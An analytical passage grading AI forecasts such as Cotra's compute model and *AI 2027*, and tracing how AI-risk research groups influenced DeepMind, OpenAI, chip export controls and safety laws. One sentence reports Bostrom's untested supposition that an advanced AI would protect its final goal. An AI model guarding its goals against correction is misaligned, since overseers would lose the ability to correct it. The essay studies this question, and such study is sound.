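None of the headline dates has arrived, but AI has reached some of the smaller milestones. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT could do so in 2022. They thought AI would take about 34 years to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, but the Olympiad results of 2025 suggest that this estimate was decades too long. They overestimated progress on manual tasks, expecting a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within about six years. In 2022 no robot could.

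### Cotra's forecast from computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. The method had five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. Her central figure was about 10^15 operations a second.
2. Use biology to suggest how much computation the training might need. A brain running for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 operations. Repeating the whole evolution of animal brains might take about 10^41. Estimates based on how artificial networks learn fall between the two.
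3. Give each of these comparisons a weight, and combine them into a range of probabilities for the amount required.
4. Project three trends: how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount required, how quickly computation gets cheaper, and how much the biggest spender will pay.
5. For each year, find the probability that the biggest spender can afford enough.

In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think a less capable system would be enough if it could automate much of AI research.

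The median date is still many years away, but people can already check the trends in the fourth step. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked them in a retrospective, which a reader quotes in the comments on Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). He found that Cotra was close on prices and on developers' willingness to spend, so she had more or less predicted the enormous data centres of recent years. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and he put the real rate at about 200%.

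After ten years of 30% annual improvement, the same computer can do about 14 times as much, compared with about 59,000 times as much at 200%.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of progress on AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found much faster improvement on problems at the edge of what AI could do. She had said she was least sure of this part of her model. An early critic had warned that such an elaborate model might depend on one or two guesses. Alexander thinks that warning was right, although the critic had mainly attacked a different guess.

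Cotra's forecast has a good record for a long-range forecast, even though its median now looks late. She published each assumption separately, so other people could find the faulty one and replace it, which isn't possible with Yudkowsky's 2001 date.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster when his group published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In 2021 he had written a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. One of his co-authors, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, thought it had been remarkably accurate. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he had predicted did not come.

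*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, until its systems become superintelligent at the end of 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He also said that vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones are more useful. Such a detailed story was unlikely to come true exactly, so the group has instead graded the pace it predicted.

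In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predicted change in each measure with the actual change. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, whereas the leading company in the scenario reached that value in June. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

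Overall, they concluded that progress on the numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A plain average of their 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged the categories instead. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would become 32, and the jump to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in 2029.

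The forecasters also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. By the end of that year, the speedup had only reached about the level they had assumed at the start. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at either 104% or 66% of the forecast pace, depending on which version of their graph is used. The first version they published contained an error.

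In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. They had also removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, among them the bad miss on SWE-bench, so the increase does not show that AI progress had caught up with the scenario by that much. They also listed new misses. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI companies into one project by mid-2026, which had not happened. Their largest error was about public opinion, since a survey showed no rise in the share of Americans who considered technology the country's most important problem.

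Kokotajlo's dates have moved both later and earlier. When they moved later, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

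The August update made these forecasts harder to grade. They now apply only if AI develops as fast as technically possible, so a missed date would not count against the group if governments or companies had slowed development. The condition is reasonable, but it gives a forecaster an excuse that outsiders will find hard to check.

A more basic problem is that the results so far provide little evidence about the group's distinctive and controversial claim, that progress will become explosive once AI can do AI research. The scenario has barely reached that stage. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily for decades could also have predicted 2025's higher revenue, better coding agents and larger data centres.

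### A check from outside the group

The survey that Epoch AI analysed is the nearest thing to an independent check, although the AI Futures Project and the publication AI Digest also worked on the analysis. The forecasts came from 421 people, and their answers show whether informed people in general expected too much or too little of 2025.

| End of 2025 | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
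|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
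| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were very accurate on two of the five benchmarks, too cautious on two and too optimistic about SWE-bench. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also been too optimistic about SWE-bench, and faulty tests may explain part of the error. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in early 2026 and found that at least 59% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct answers. A model that solved all the other problems would score only about 84% unless it also happened to satisfy the faulty tests, and both forecasts were above that.

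The largest error was in the forecast for revenue, which was nearly twice the median forecast. The starting figure was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that a current figure would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

Most of these people were already inclined to expect rapid progress, and half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so predicting next year's test scores correctly is poor evidence that someone is right about the next 20 years.

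The Forecasting Research Institute has studied forecasters who expect less of AI, and these forecasters have made larger errors in the other direction, underestimating progress. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. In its 2022 tournament, specialists gave about a 9% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025, and "superforecasters", forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, gave about 2%. Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much AI could help people without training in biology.

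*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and the institute's panels predicted slower progress. Kokotajlo's group was probably closer on what AI could do in 2025, but this judgement does not cover its dates for superintelligence.

### Races, agents and takeoff

In their best-known claims, these organisations predicted what kind of thing would happen but not when. To grade those claims fairly, someone has to specify what would count as being right.

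Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model implied that close competition would make developers less careful. The claim would be right if a developer dropped a precaution that it would have kept had no rival been close. The competition is close. Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead, and now think the lead is two months at most. OpenAI put the mechanism in writing in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

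But being allowed to lower a standard doesn't mean a company has lowered it, and companies also published more safety rules in 2025 than before. Companies might have been even more careful without rivals, but nobody can observe that. The evidence supports the direction of the forecast but not any estimate of how large the effect is.

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Tallinn were right about agents, if an agent is a system that carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Early agents were unreliable, however. General assistants that book trips or order food struggled to find users in 2025. Coding agents did much better, and by September of that year Anthropic's was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million.

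Bostrom also meant that an advanced system would have a lasting final goal and would protect it. Nobody has shown this of current systems, and this stronger claim is much harder to test. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed out that, unlike a score on a coding test, the statement that a model is aligned can't be graded until something goes wrong.

Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast that takeoff would be sudden and local should be judged separately on each claim. He imagined that a small team in a basement could start a takeoff without much computing power. According to Garfinkel, he also thought it plausible that economic output would then grow by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated content would matter more.

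Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky on where AI would come from. The leading systems come from companies that spend billions of dollars on chips and data, and several companies have systems of similar ability. Chinese developers are only about four months behind on one combined measure, though Lifland and colleagues suspect the true gap is larger. A single project could still move far ahead of the others, but so far none has had the kind of local lead Yudkowsky described.

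Nobody can yet grade the forecasts of how suddenly AI will advance, because they are about what happens once AI can do most AI research. The feedback that Yudkowsky described has begun in a weak form. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo guesses that the speed-up is about 2 times. Coding is only part of AI research, which still depends on scarce computing power.

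AI researchers were already divided over the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 54% of respondents thought an argument for one had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, similar to the 51% in 2016.

### Which comparisons are fair

Bostrom's hardware forecast was far more accurate than Yudkowsky's date for building an AI, but this is weak evidence that Bostrom was the better forecaster, because he extended a reliable trend while Yudkowsky predicted that his own team would make a breakthrough. Comparing Cotra with Kokotajlo's group on their dates alone would be just as unfair, because the group had five more years of evidence. None of these four forecasts clearly belongs to an organisation. Bostrom made his before his institute existed, and Cotra's was a draft by one member of a large staff.

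GovAI, CSET and the Cambridge centres mostly studied institutions and policies, so they made fewer dated predictions. That counts neither for nor against them here, since an organisation that published no forecasts hasn't done better than one that published bad ones.

Hindsight affects judgements of the conceptual claims most. In 2026 it is easy to notice that Hanson was right about content and Tallinn about agents, because those subjects turned out to matter. A fair grader would list everything an organisation had predicted before checking any of the results. Garfinkel did not do this for Yudkowsky, and nobody has done it for the Future of Humanity Institute.

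The 2008 debate is one of the fairer comparisons, because Hanson and Yudkowsky answered the same question at the same time. The 2025 survey is another, because all the forecasters answered identical questions. Cotra came third of 421, and Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, came 14th. Those scores are for individuals, but the same method could be used to score organisations. The survey ran again for 2026, and if research groups entered under their own names, a donor could compare them directly.

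## What reached laboratories and governments

Decisions are harder to grade than forecasts, because several groups usually push for the same decision and each can claim it afterwards. A claim of influence is easier to check in five parts:

1. **A dated proposal.** The organisation put its idea forward before the decision.
2. **A route.** The idea could have reached the person who decided, for example through a meeting or a former colleague.
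3. **A matching decision.** The result resembles the proposal in its details as well as its general direction.
4. **Outside testimony.** Somebody other than the claimant, preferably the person who decided, confirms that the idea mattered.
5. **An account of what would have happened anyway.**

The table rates an organisation's involvement in a decision separately from its effect on the outcome, because it can clearly have taken part in a decision that would have gone the same way without it. The ratings are judgements, explained below.

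| Case | Evidence that the organisations took part | Evidence that the result depended on them | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of DeepMind and OpenAI | Strong | Moderate | Both are leading AI developers |
| British risk policy and the AI Security Institute | Moderate | Weak | The institute tests models but cannot block a release |
| American chip controls of October 2022 | Strong | Moderate | In force, with many amendments |
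| American executive order of October 2023 | Strong | Moderate for its rules on the largest models, weak for the rest | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Companies' safety policies and later laws | Strong for the policies, moderate for the laws | Moderate | Policies continue, some in looser form; California's law is in force, and New York's starts in January 2027 |
| *AI 2027* and American politicians | Strong for attention, weak for decisions | Weak | The government has not adopted the slowdown its authors want |

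### DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Legg had known the Singularity Institute's circle for years. His doctoral thesis proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence and won a prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*. He and Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, records that Hassabis met Peter Thiel through the conference and secured his backing for DeepMind. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping connect DeepMind to Thiel.

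Jaan Tallinn invested as well, though not in the first round, and his fund ended up with about 1% of the company.

The Singularity Institute introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, an investor it had helped to persuade that general AI was worth taking seriously. It did not propose founding the company. Few investors in 2010 would have backed a company that had no product and wanted to build AGI, so the introduction may well have mattered. Without Thiel, Legg would probably have kept trying, since he had worked on general AI with Ben Goertzel about ten years earlier, but DeepMind might have started later or smaller. Google bought it for £400 million in 2014, according to the New Statesman (2026).

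Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly influenced the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both praised the book publicly before they helped to found the company in December 2015. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, that the answer was almost certainly no, and that somebody other than Google should therefore do it first. The email later became public in a lawsuit. Hagey reports another connection, which is that Thiel and Altman had discussed DeepMind's progress.

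In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman made that decision himself, but he was also needling a prominent critic of his company. The email is better evidence because he wrote it at the time of the decision and for a private reader. It shows that fear of AI and of Google's lead was among the reasons for founding OpenAI, but not how much of that fear came from the institutes.

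### From *Future Proof* to the AI Security Institute

In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks. Toby Ord led its 11 authors, who came mostly from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes and GovAI. Their proposals included a chief risk officer for the government and more technical expertise on AI in the civil service.

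Sandberg reports that the Paymaster General, a minister in the Cabinet Office, mentioned *Future Proof* favourably in a speech, and that several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book at the United Nations that September. In the same month the government said in its national AI strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of AGI not aligned with human values. In December 2022 the government announced a new head of resilience, whose job was similar to the proposed chief risk officer's but narrower.

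This is good evidence that ministers had heard of the ideas, but the pandemic is a strong rival explanation for the decisions. The government had promised a resilience strategy in March 2021, before *Future Proof* came out. A House of Lords committee also recommended a chief risk officer that year. Its support was not fully independent, because Martin Rees, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was a member.

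In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. Two years later, Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to do this. Whittlestone and Jade Leung, now the institute's chief technology officer, both co-wrote *Future Proof*.

No minister has publicly traced the decision to either publication. Between the publications and the decision, ChatGPT came out and Rishi Sunak became prime minister. He met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and the New Statesman reports that Hassabis briefed him that year on whether AI was an existential threat. A prime minister would probably have wanted some expert body after that, whatever a think tank had written in 2021. The research groups' clearest contribution was training people whom the government could hire quickly.

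Their influence over the purpose of British AI policy has been less secure. Hassabis returned in November 2024 to address Keir Starmer's cabinet, which was short of money and agreed at that meeting to commit to AI. Three months later the government removed "safety" from the institute's name.

### CSET and the chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the American government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Sheehan (2022), in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, companies needed a hard-to-get licence, which largely deprived China of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale.

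Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, had published on chip export controls for years before the US rules of 2022. In 2020 Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn proposed that democracies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment so that China would keep depending on imported chips. The 2022 rules went further than that proposal, restricting China's access to the most advanced chips as well as the equipment.

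Khan became a director for technology and national security at the White House in April 2021. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. The news site Semafor described Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

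*The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) defended the new rules. Kevin Wolf was a CSET fellow who had run export controls at the Commerce Department. His experience would have been useful to anyone writing such rules, but his support for them after the decision is not evidence that he shaped it.

Some controls would very probably have come anyway. The first Trump administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei. *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2022) quotes technology experts who called the 2022 rules similar but far broader. A national commission on AI had also recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, but Matheny was one of its commissioners, so its recommendation doesn't clearly show what would have happened without CSET. CSET's people most plausibly affected how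 broad the rules were and how closely they targeted AI.

Influence on a policy doesn't show that the policy worked. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone containing a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to stop Chinese production at about 14 nanometres. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the manufacturer did this with older equipment by breaking each complex pattern into several simpler ones and printing them on top of one another. Nvidia had also sold China a version of its AI chips that stayed just under the export limits. The American government tightened the rules that October.

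In May 2025, the second Trump administration rescinded a January 2025 rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The 2022 controls on China remained, although in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a considerably more capable chip than before. The Washington Examiner's statement that the administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports" could therefore mislead readers.

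### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects from civil rights to immigration. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests.

Much of the public record on RAND's role comes from an opponent, Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. He wrote to Matheny, who had become RAND's chief executive, to demand documents. According to his letter, Matheny had acknowledged days before the order was signed that RAND helped the White House draft it. Cruz also cites a Politico report that RAND staff provided substantial written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

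Cruz's letter is useful as outside testimony because he had no wish to flatter RAND. But he had reason to exaggerate its role, since he wanted to present the order as the work of a small group with ties to AI companies. The two sides disagree about how much RAND wrote, but both accept that it contributed.

Cruz's strongest-looking evidence is that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee. But Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, 41 days before the signing. RAND may already have been advising the White House by then, so his testimony could just as easily have reflected a draft of the order as influenced it. Earlier RAND memos would be better evidence, but they are not public.

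The Biden administration would almost certainly have issued some order on AI even without RAND's work, since in July 2023 it had already persuaded seven AI companies to promise outside testing of their models. RAND most likely affected the order's technical rules for the largest models.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. Part of the idea returned in June 2026, when, according to the American Institute of Physics, Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government 30 days of early access to their latest models. The new order rules out mandatory licensing. The White House had abruptly cancelled the signing of an earlier, reportedly stricter version.

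### Safety policies and the laws that followed

A frontier safety policy is a company's written promise to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities named in advance, and to take stated precautions if a model has them. The evaluation group now called METR developed the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic thanked the group at the time and said the group's framework had inspired its approach. This is the best testimony in any of the six cases because it came immediately and from the organisation that made the decision.

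GovAI's influence is harder to separate from that of its former staff. In July 2023 its researchers and co-authors from several AI companies proposed safety standards for the most capable models, reporting requirements, and ways to enforce the standards. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had by then joined Google DeepMind, and he helped introduce the company's safety policy in May 2024. Both Dafoe and the idea came from the research groups, but the company could have hired someone else to write a similar policy.

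Governments then spread the practice. Before the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments, including a promise to publish policies of this kind. Some would no doubt have written rules anyway to reassure customers and regulators, but probably not with the same combination of thresholds, tests and precautions.

California made part of this compulsory in September 2025. Its law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the main threshold in Biden's order, which was no longer in force. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also asks companies that sign it to write a safety framework. These texts closely resemble the companies' policies, which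 is good evidence that they were modelled on those policies, but campaigners, legislators and the companies themselves also shaped them.

The laws are not secure either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Companies can also loosen their own policies, and a law that requires a company to follow its own framework leaves it much freedom over what the framework contains.

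The Future of Life Institute says it "helped shape" the European Union's AI Act through years of policy work. It did campaign early for the Act to cover general-purpose systems, and the final text does. But this is the institute's own account, and ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, which would have made it hard to leave such systems out. The institute also supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

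### *AI 2027* and the vice president

Rodriguez and Cox count Vice President JD Vance among the millions who read the scenario *AI 2027*, and Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, he replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

Readers of the scenario disagreed about what this showed. One thought the scenario had failed completely, since Vance still reasoned in terms of an arms race. Another answered that American officials had thought that way for more than a decade, so it was a great success that a vice president would even discuss a pause. Both were describing his opinions and could not point to a decision.

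Vance has continued to express unease about AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts his unease with the administration's support for deregulation and new data centres. He objected to people treating AI as a person and to certain uses of it, which has little to do with the danger Kokotajlo describes. Trump's voluntary order of June 2026 also falls far short of what the AI Futures Project wants.

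### The charge of undue influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report in Fortune, called this covert influence by an organisation "backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and tied to leading AI firms". Critics said the fellows drew attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative ones, and that licensing rules would protect large companies from smaller rivals.

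The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that selects and trains the fellows. Horizon says it takes no positions on policy and doesn't direct the fellows' work.

Later versions of the charge focused on RAND and CSET. Cruz said Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, while The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* gives a total of $25 million. Cruz also pointed out that Matheny sat on Horizon's board and on the trust that oversees Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner, CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, when it had almost no other funders. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

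Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He had joined the government under a law that lets agencies borrow university staff, and he noted that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

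In Britain the critics came mostly from the left. Byline Times (2023) objected to Paul Christiano's role on the government's AI taskforce. Christiano had worked at OpenAI. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with Holden Karnofsky. The department responsible did not respond when asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by the campaign group The Citizens, described similar connections, including that one of Sunak's advisers had co-founded an investment firm whose investors included Hassabis and Suleyman. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that Sunak later sought official advice on a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. He had left office more than a year before, so the post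 is weak evidence about his decisions in 2023.

The British technology secretary justified the 2023 summit's focus by saying that nobody had done in-depth work solely on the most advanced AI. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, replied in *AI Safety Summit* that many well-resourced organisations, often with connections to technology companies, worked on exactly that. This criticism doesn't depend on anyone having a conflict of interest. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the group says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus.

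The gifts and connections are mostly documented, but it is much less clear that they influenced decisions. Donors often choose people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner itself says, and Matheny had worked on the security risks of new technology for years before CSET existed. Some of the accusations are also factually wrong. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz's share of Facebook.

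The claim that the policies served the funders' companies is also doubtful. Biden's reporting rule applied only to the largest models, so it burdened companies like Anthropic and OpenAI and spared smaller rivals. Chip controls are an exception, because Anthropic supports them and they hurt its Chinese competitors, so the policy matched the funder's financial interest. The security argument for the controls may still be right, but this overlap is a good reason to want advice from people with no stake in the result.

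AlgorithmWatch's objection is the hardest to answer. A minister who consults ten experts may hear the same funder's priorities from all of them, even if no one has behaved improperly. Disclosure would help the minister notice this, but it would not supply experts without ties to that funder.

### Did the institutes speed up AI?

Some critics think the institutes' largest effect was to hasten the danger they warned about. Telling ambitious people that AI could become the most powerful technology in history gives them a reason to be careful and a reason to build it first. Altman's 2015 email contains both reactions. Yudkowsky, who did much to spread the idea, has written that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

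Other evidence supports this view besides DeepMind's introduction to Thiel. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year, and OpenAI spent only about $30 million in 2017. The grant also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, which Open Philanthropy hoped would make the company safer. Former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in it. Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, so people who feared a race have helped fund another company in it.

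Safety research has sometimes also improved products. Christiano led early work on training AI with human ratings of its answers. OpenAI used this method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that the research sped up AI only slightly, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful.

The usual reply to this argument is that advanced AI was coming anyway. Researchers in Toronto showed the power of deep learning in 2012 by training a large network on graphics chips, and Google's staff invented the transformer in 2017. Neither advance depended on the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Chips were also getting cheaper, and Google, Facebook and Chinese companies had their own reasons to invest.

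This answer is convincing over decades but less so over a few years. Google had the transformer first, but OpenAI was quicker to bet on much larger language models and to release a public chatbot. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited longer. If the institutes helped bring about OpenAI, they may have made today's systems arrive some years earlier, though nobody has produced a careful estimate.

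Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much the lost time would have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the institutes brought advanced AI forward by two years, and that each extra year of preparation would have cut the risk by half a percentage point. To have done more good than harm, they would need to have reduced the risk by more than one percentage point in other ways, through research, trained people and better policies.

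If DeepMind and OpenAI would have started at much the same time without the institutes, the institutes deserve little blame for the harm, but also little credit for the fact that both companies had founders who took the risks seriously. Thiel, at least, no longer shares the concern. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he said in a September 2025 lecture that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

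## Claims to be the only or the leading organisation

How much credit an organisation deserves depends on what others would have done without it. Several of these organisations have addressed this on their websites or in appeals to donors, some by calling themselves the leading group in their subject and others by saying that almost nobody else works on it. Outsiders can check such a claim once they know exactly what it covers.

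### What the organisations have said about themselves

Sandberg collected the statements of purpose from the Future of Humanity Institute's website. In October 2005 the new institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort" at understanding its own long-term prospects. The versions of 2007, 2008 and 2010 were more modest. In October 2011 the institute called itself "the leading research centre" on big-picture questions for human civilisation, which Sandberg describes as boastful. That claim was gone by 2016, but in 2020 the institute called itself "a unique world-leading research center". This wording was still there in 2022, when the institute lost the ability to update the site. Sandberg leaves for the future the question of whether the institute achieved its 2005 aim.

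In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that his own organisation, the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford were the two "working most directly to reduce AI risk". *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn as saying that the importance of the Singularity Institute's work "cannot be overestimated", because humanity has only one chance to get the transition to smarter machines right. His reason concerns the problem itself and doesn't depend on how many other groups were working on it.

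AI Impacts has claimed that its kind of work is neglected, not that it is the only or leading organisation doing it. In *Why work at AI Impacts?*, Grace (2022) guessed that 10 to 100 times as much labour went into intervening in AI risk as into understanding the situation. She named the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the forecasting site Metaculus as other places to work on understanding it.

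Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) makes a similar case. Its founders believed that existential risks need "a great deal more scientific investigation than they presently receive", according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge page for donors. According to its own website, the centre is part of a larger institute that opened in 2023 to support "world-leading research". GovAI likewise stresses a gap, with Garfinkel remarking in its annual report, published in 2026, that decision-makers often lack basic facts about AI. GovAI also claims to have been early, crediting Dafoe's 2018 agenda with helping to define the field.

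### A test in five steps

These claims are easier to judge if someone works through them in a fixed order:

1. State the class the organisation belongs to: its question, its method, and whether it is a university centre, a nonprofit, a think tank or something else.
2. Fix the date.
3. List the other members of the class, using sources that do not depend on the claimant.
4. Measure how much of each organisation's staff or published work is about the question.
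5. Ask whether somebody else would have done the work.

A claim to be the only or the leading organisation depends most on how its class is defined, because any organisation is the only one of its kind if the description is narrow enough. The 13 groups that pass the test for sustained strategic analysis at the end of 2026 each have a different main question. For example, MIRI's Technical Governance Team could call itself the only one of them that mainly studies how countries could verify a halt to AI development. A donor would learn from this what the team does, but not how well the team does it.

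Independent lists can be hard to find, because a source that looks independent may repeat an organisation's description of itself. A good place to start is a funder's review of a whole subject, such as GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which has a section on who else is working on the problem. A funder's page about a single grant is less reliable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023), which announces a grant of $162,000, says that AI Impacts works in "the most neglected areas of AI strategy and forecasting". The next sentence, about the intended audience, is identical to one on the AI Impacts website, so the funder probably took its description from AI Impacts.

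Founding dates can mislead too. The EA Forum page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* dates the Cambridge centre to 2012, but CSER's first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. It is also sometimes unclear what counts as a separate organisation. In October 2023, AI Impacts said on its wiki that it "lives at" MIRI, though most lists give it a separate entry.

Ranking organisations by their focus on AI can give the opposite order to ranking them by size. CSER has described itself as having a full-time team of 14, with AI as one of four research areas, and the 2025 count of AI safety jobs gave it about three posts. On those figures, roughly a fifth of the centre works on AI. AI Impacts works only on AI, but it has always been tiny. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported two grants totalling $58,010, enough for one part-time researcher until September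 2016. AI Impacts had two full-time staff in March 2022 and four in October 2023. A donor who looked only at focus would strongly prefer AI Impacts, while one who counted the people working on AI would find little difference between the two.

### Three claims tested

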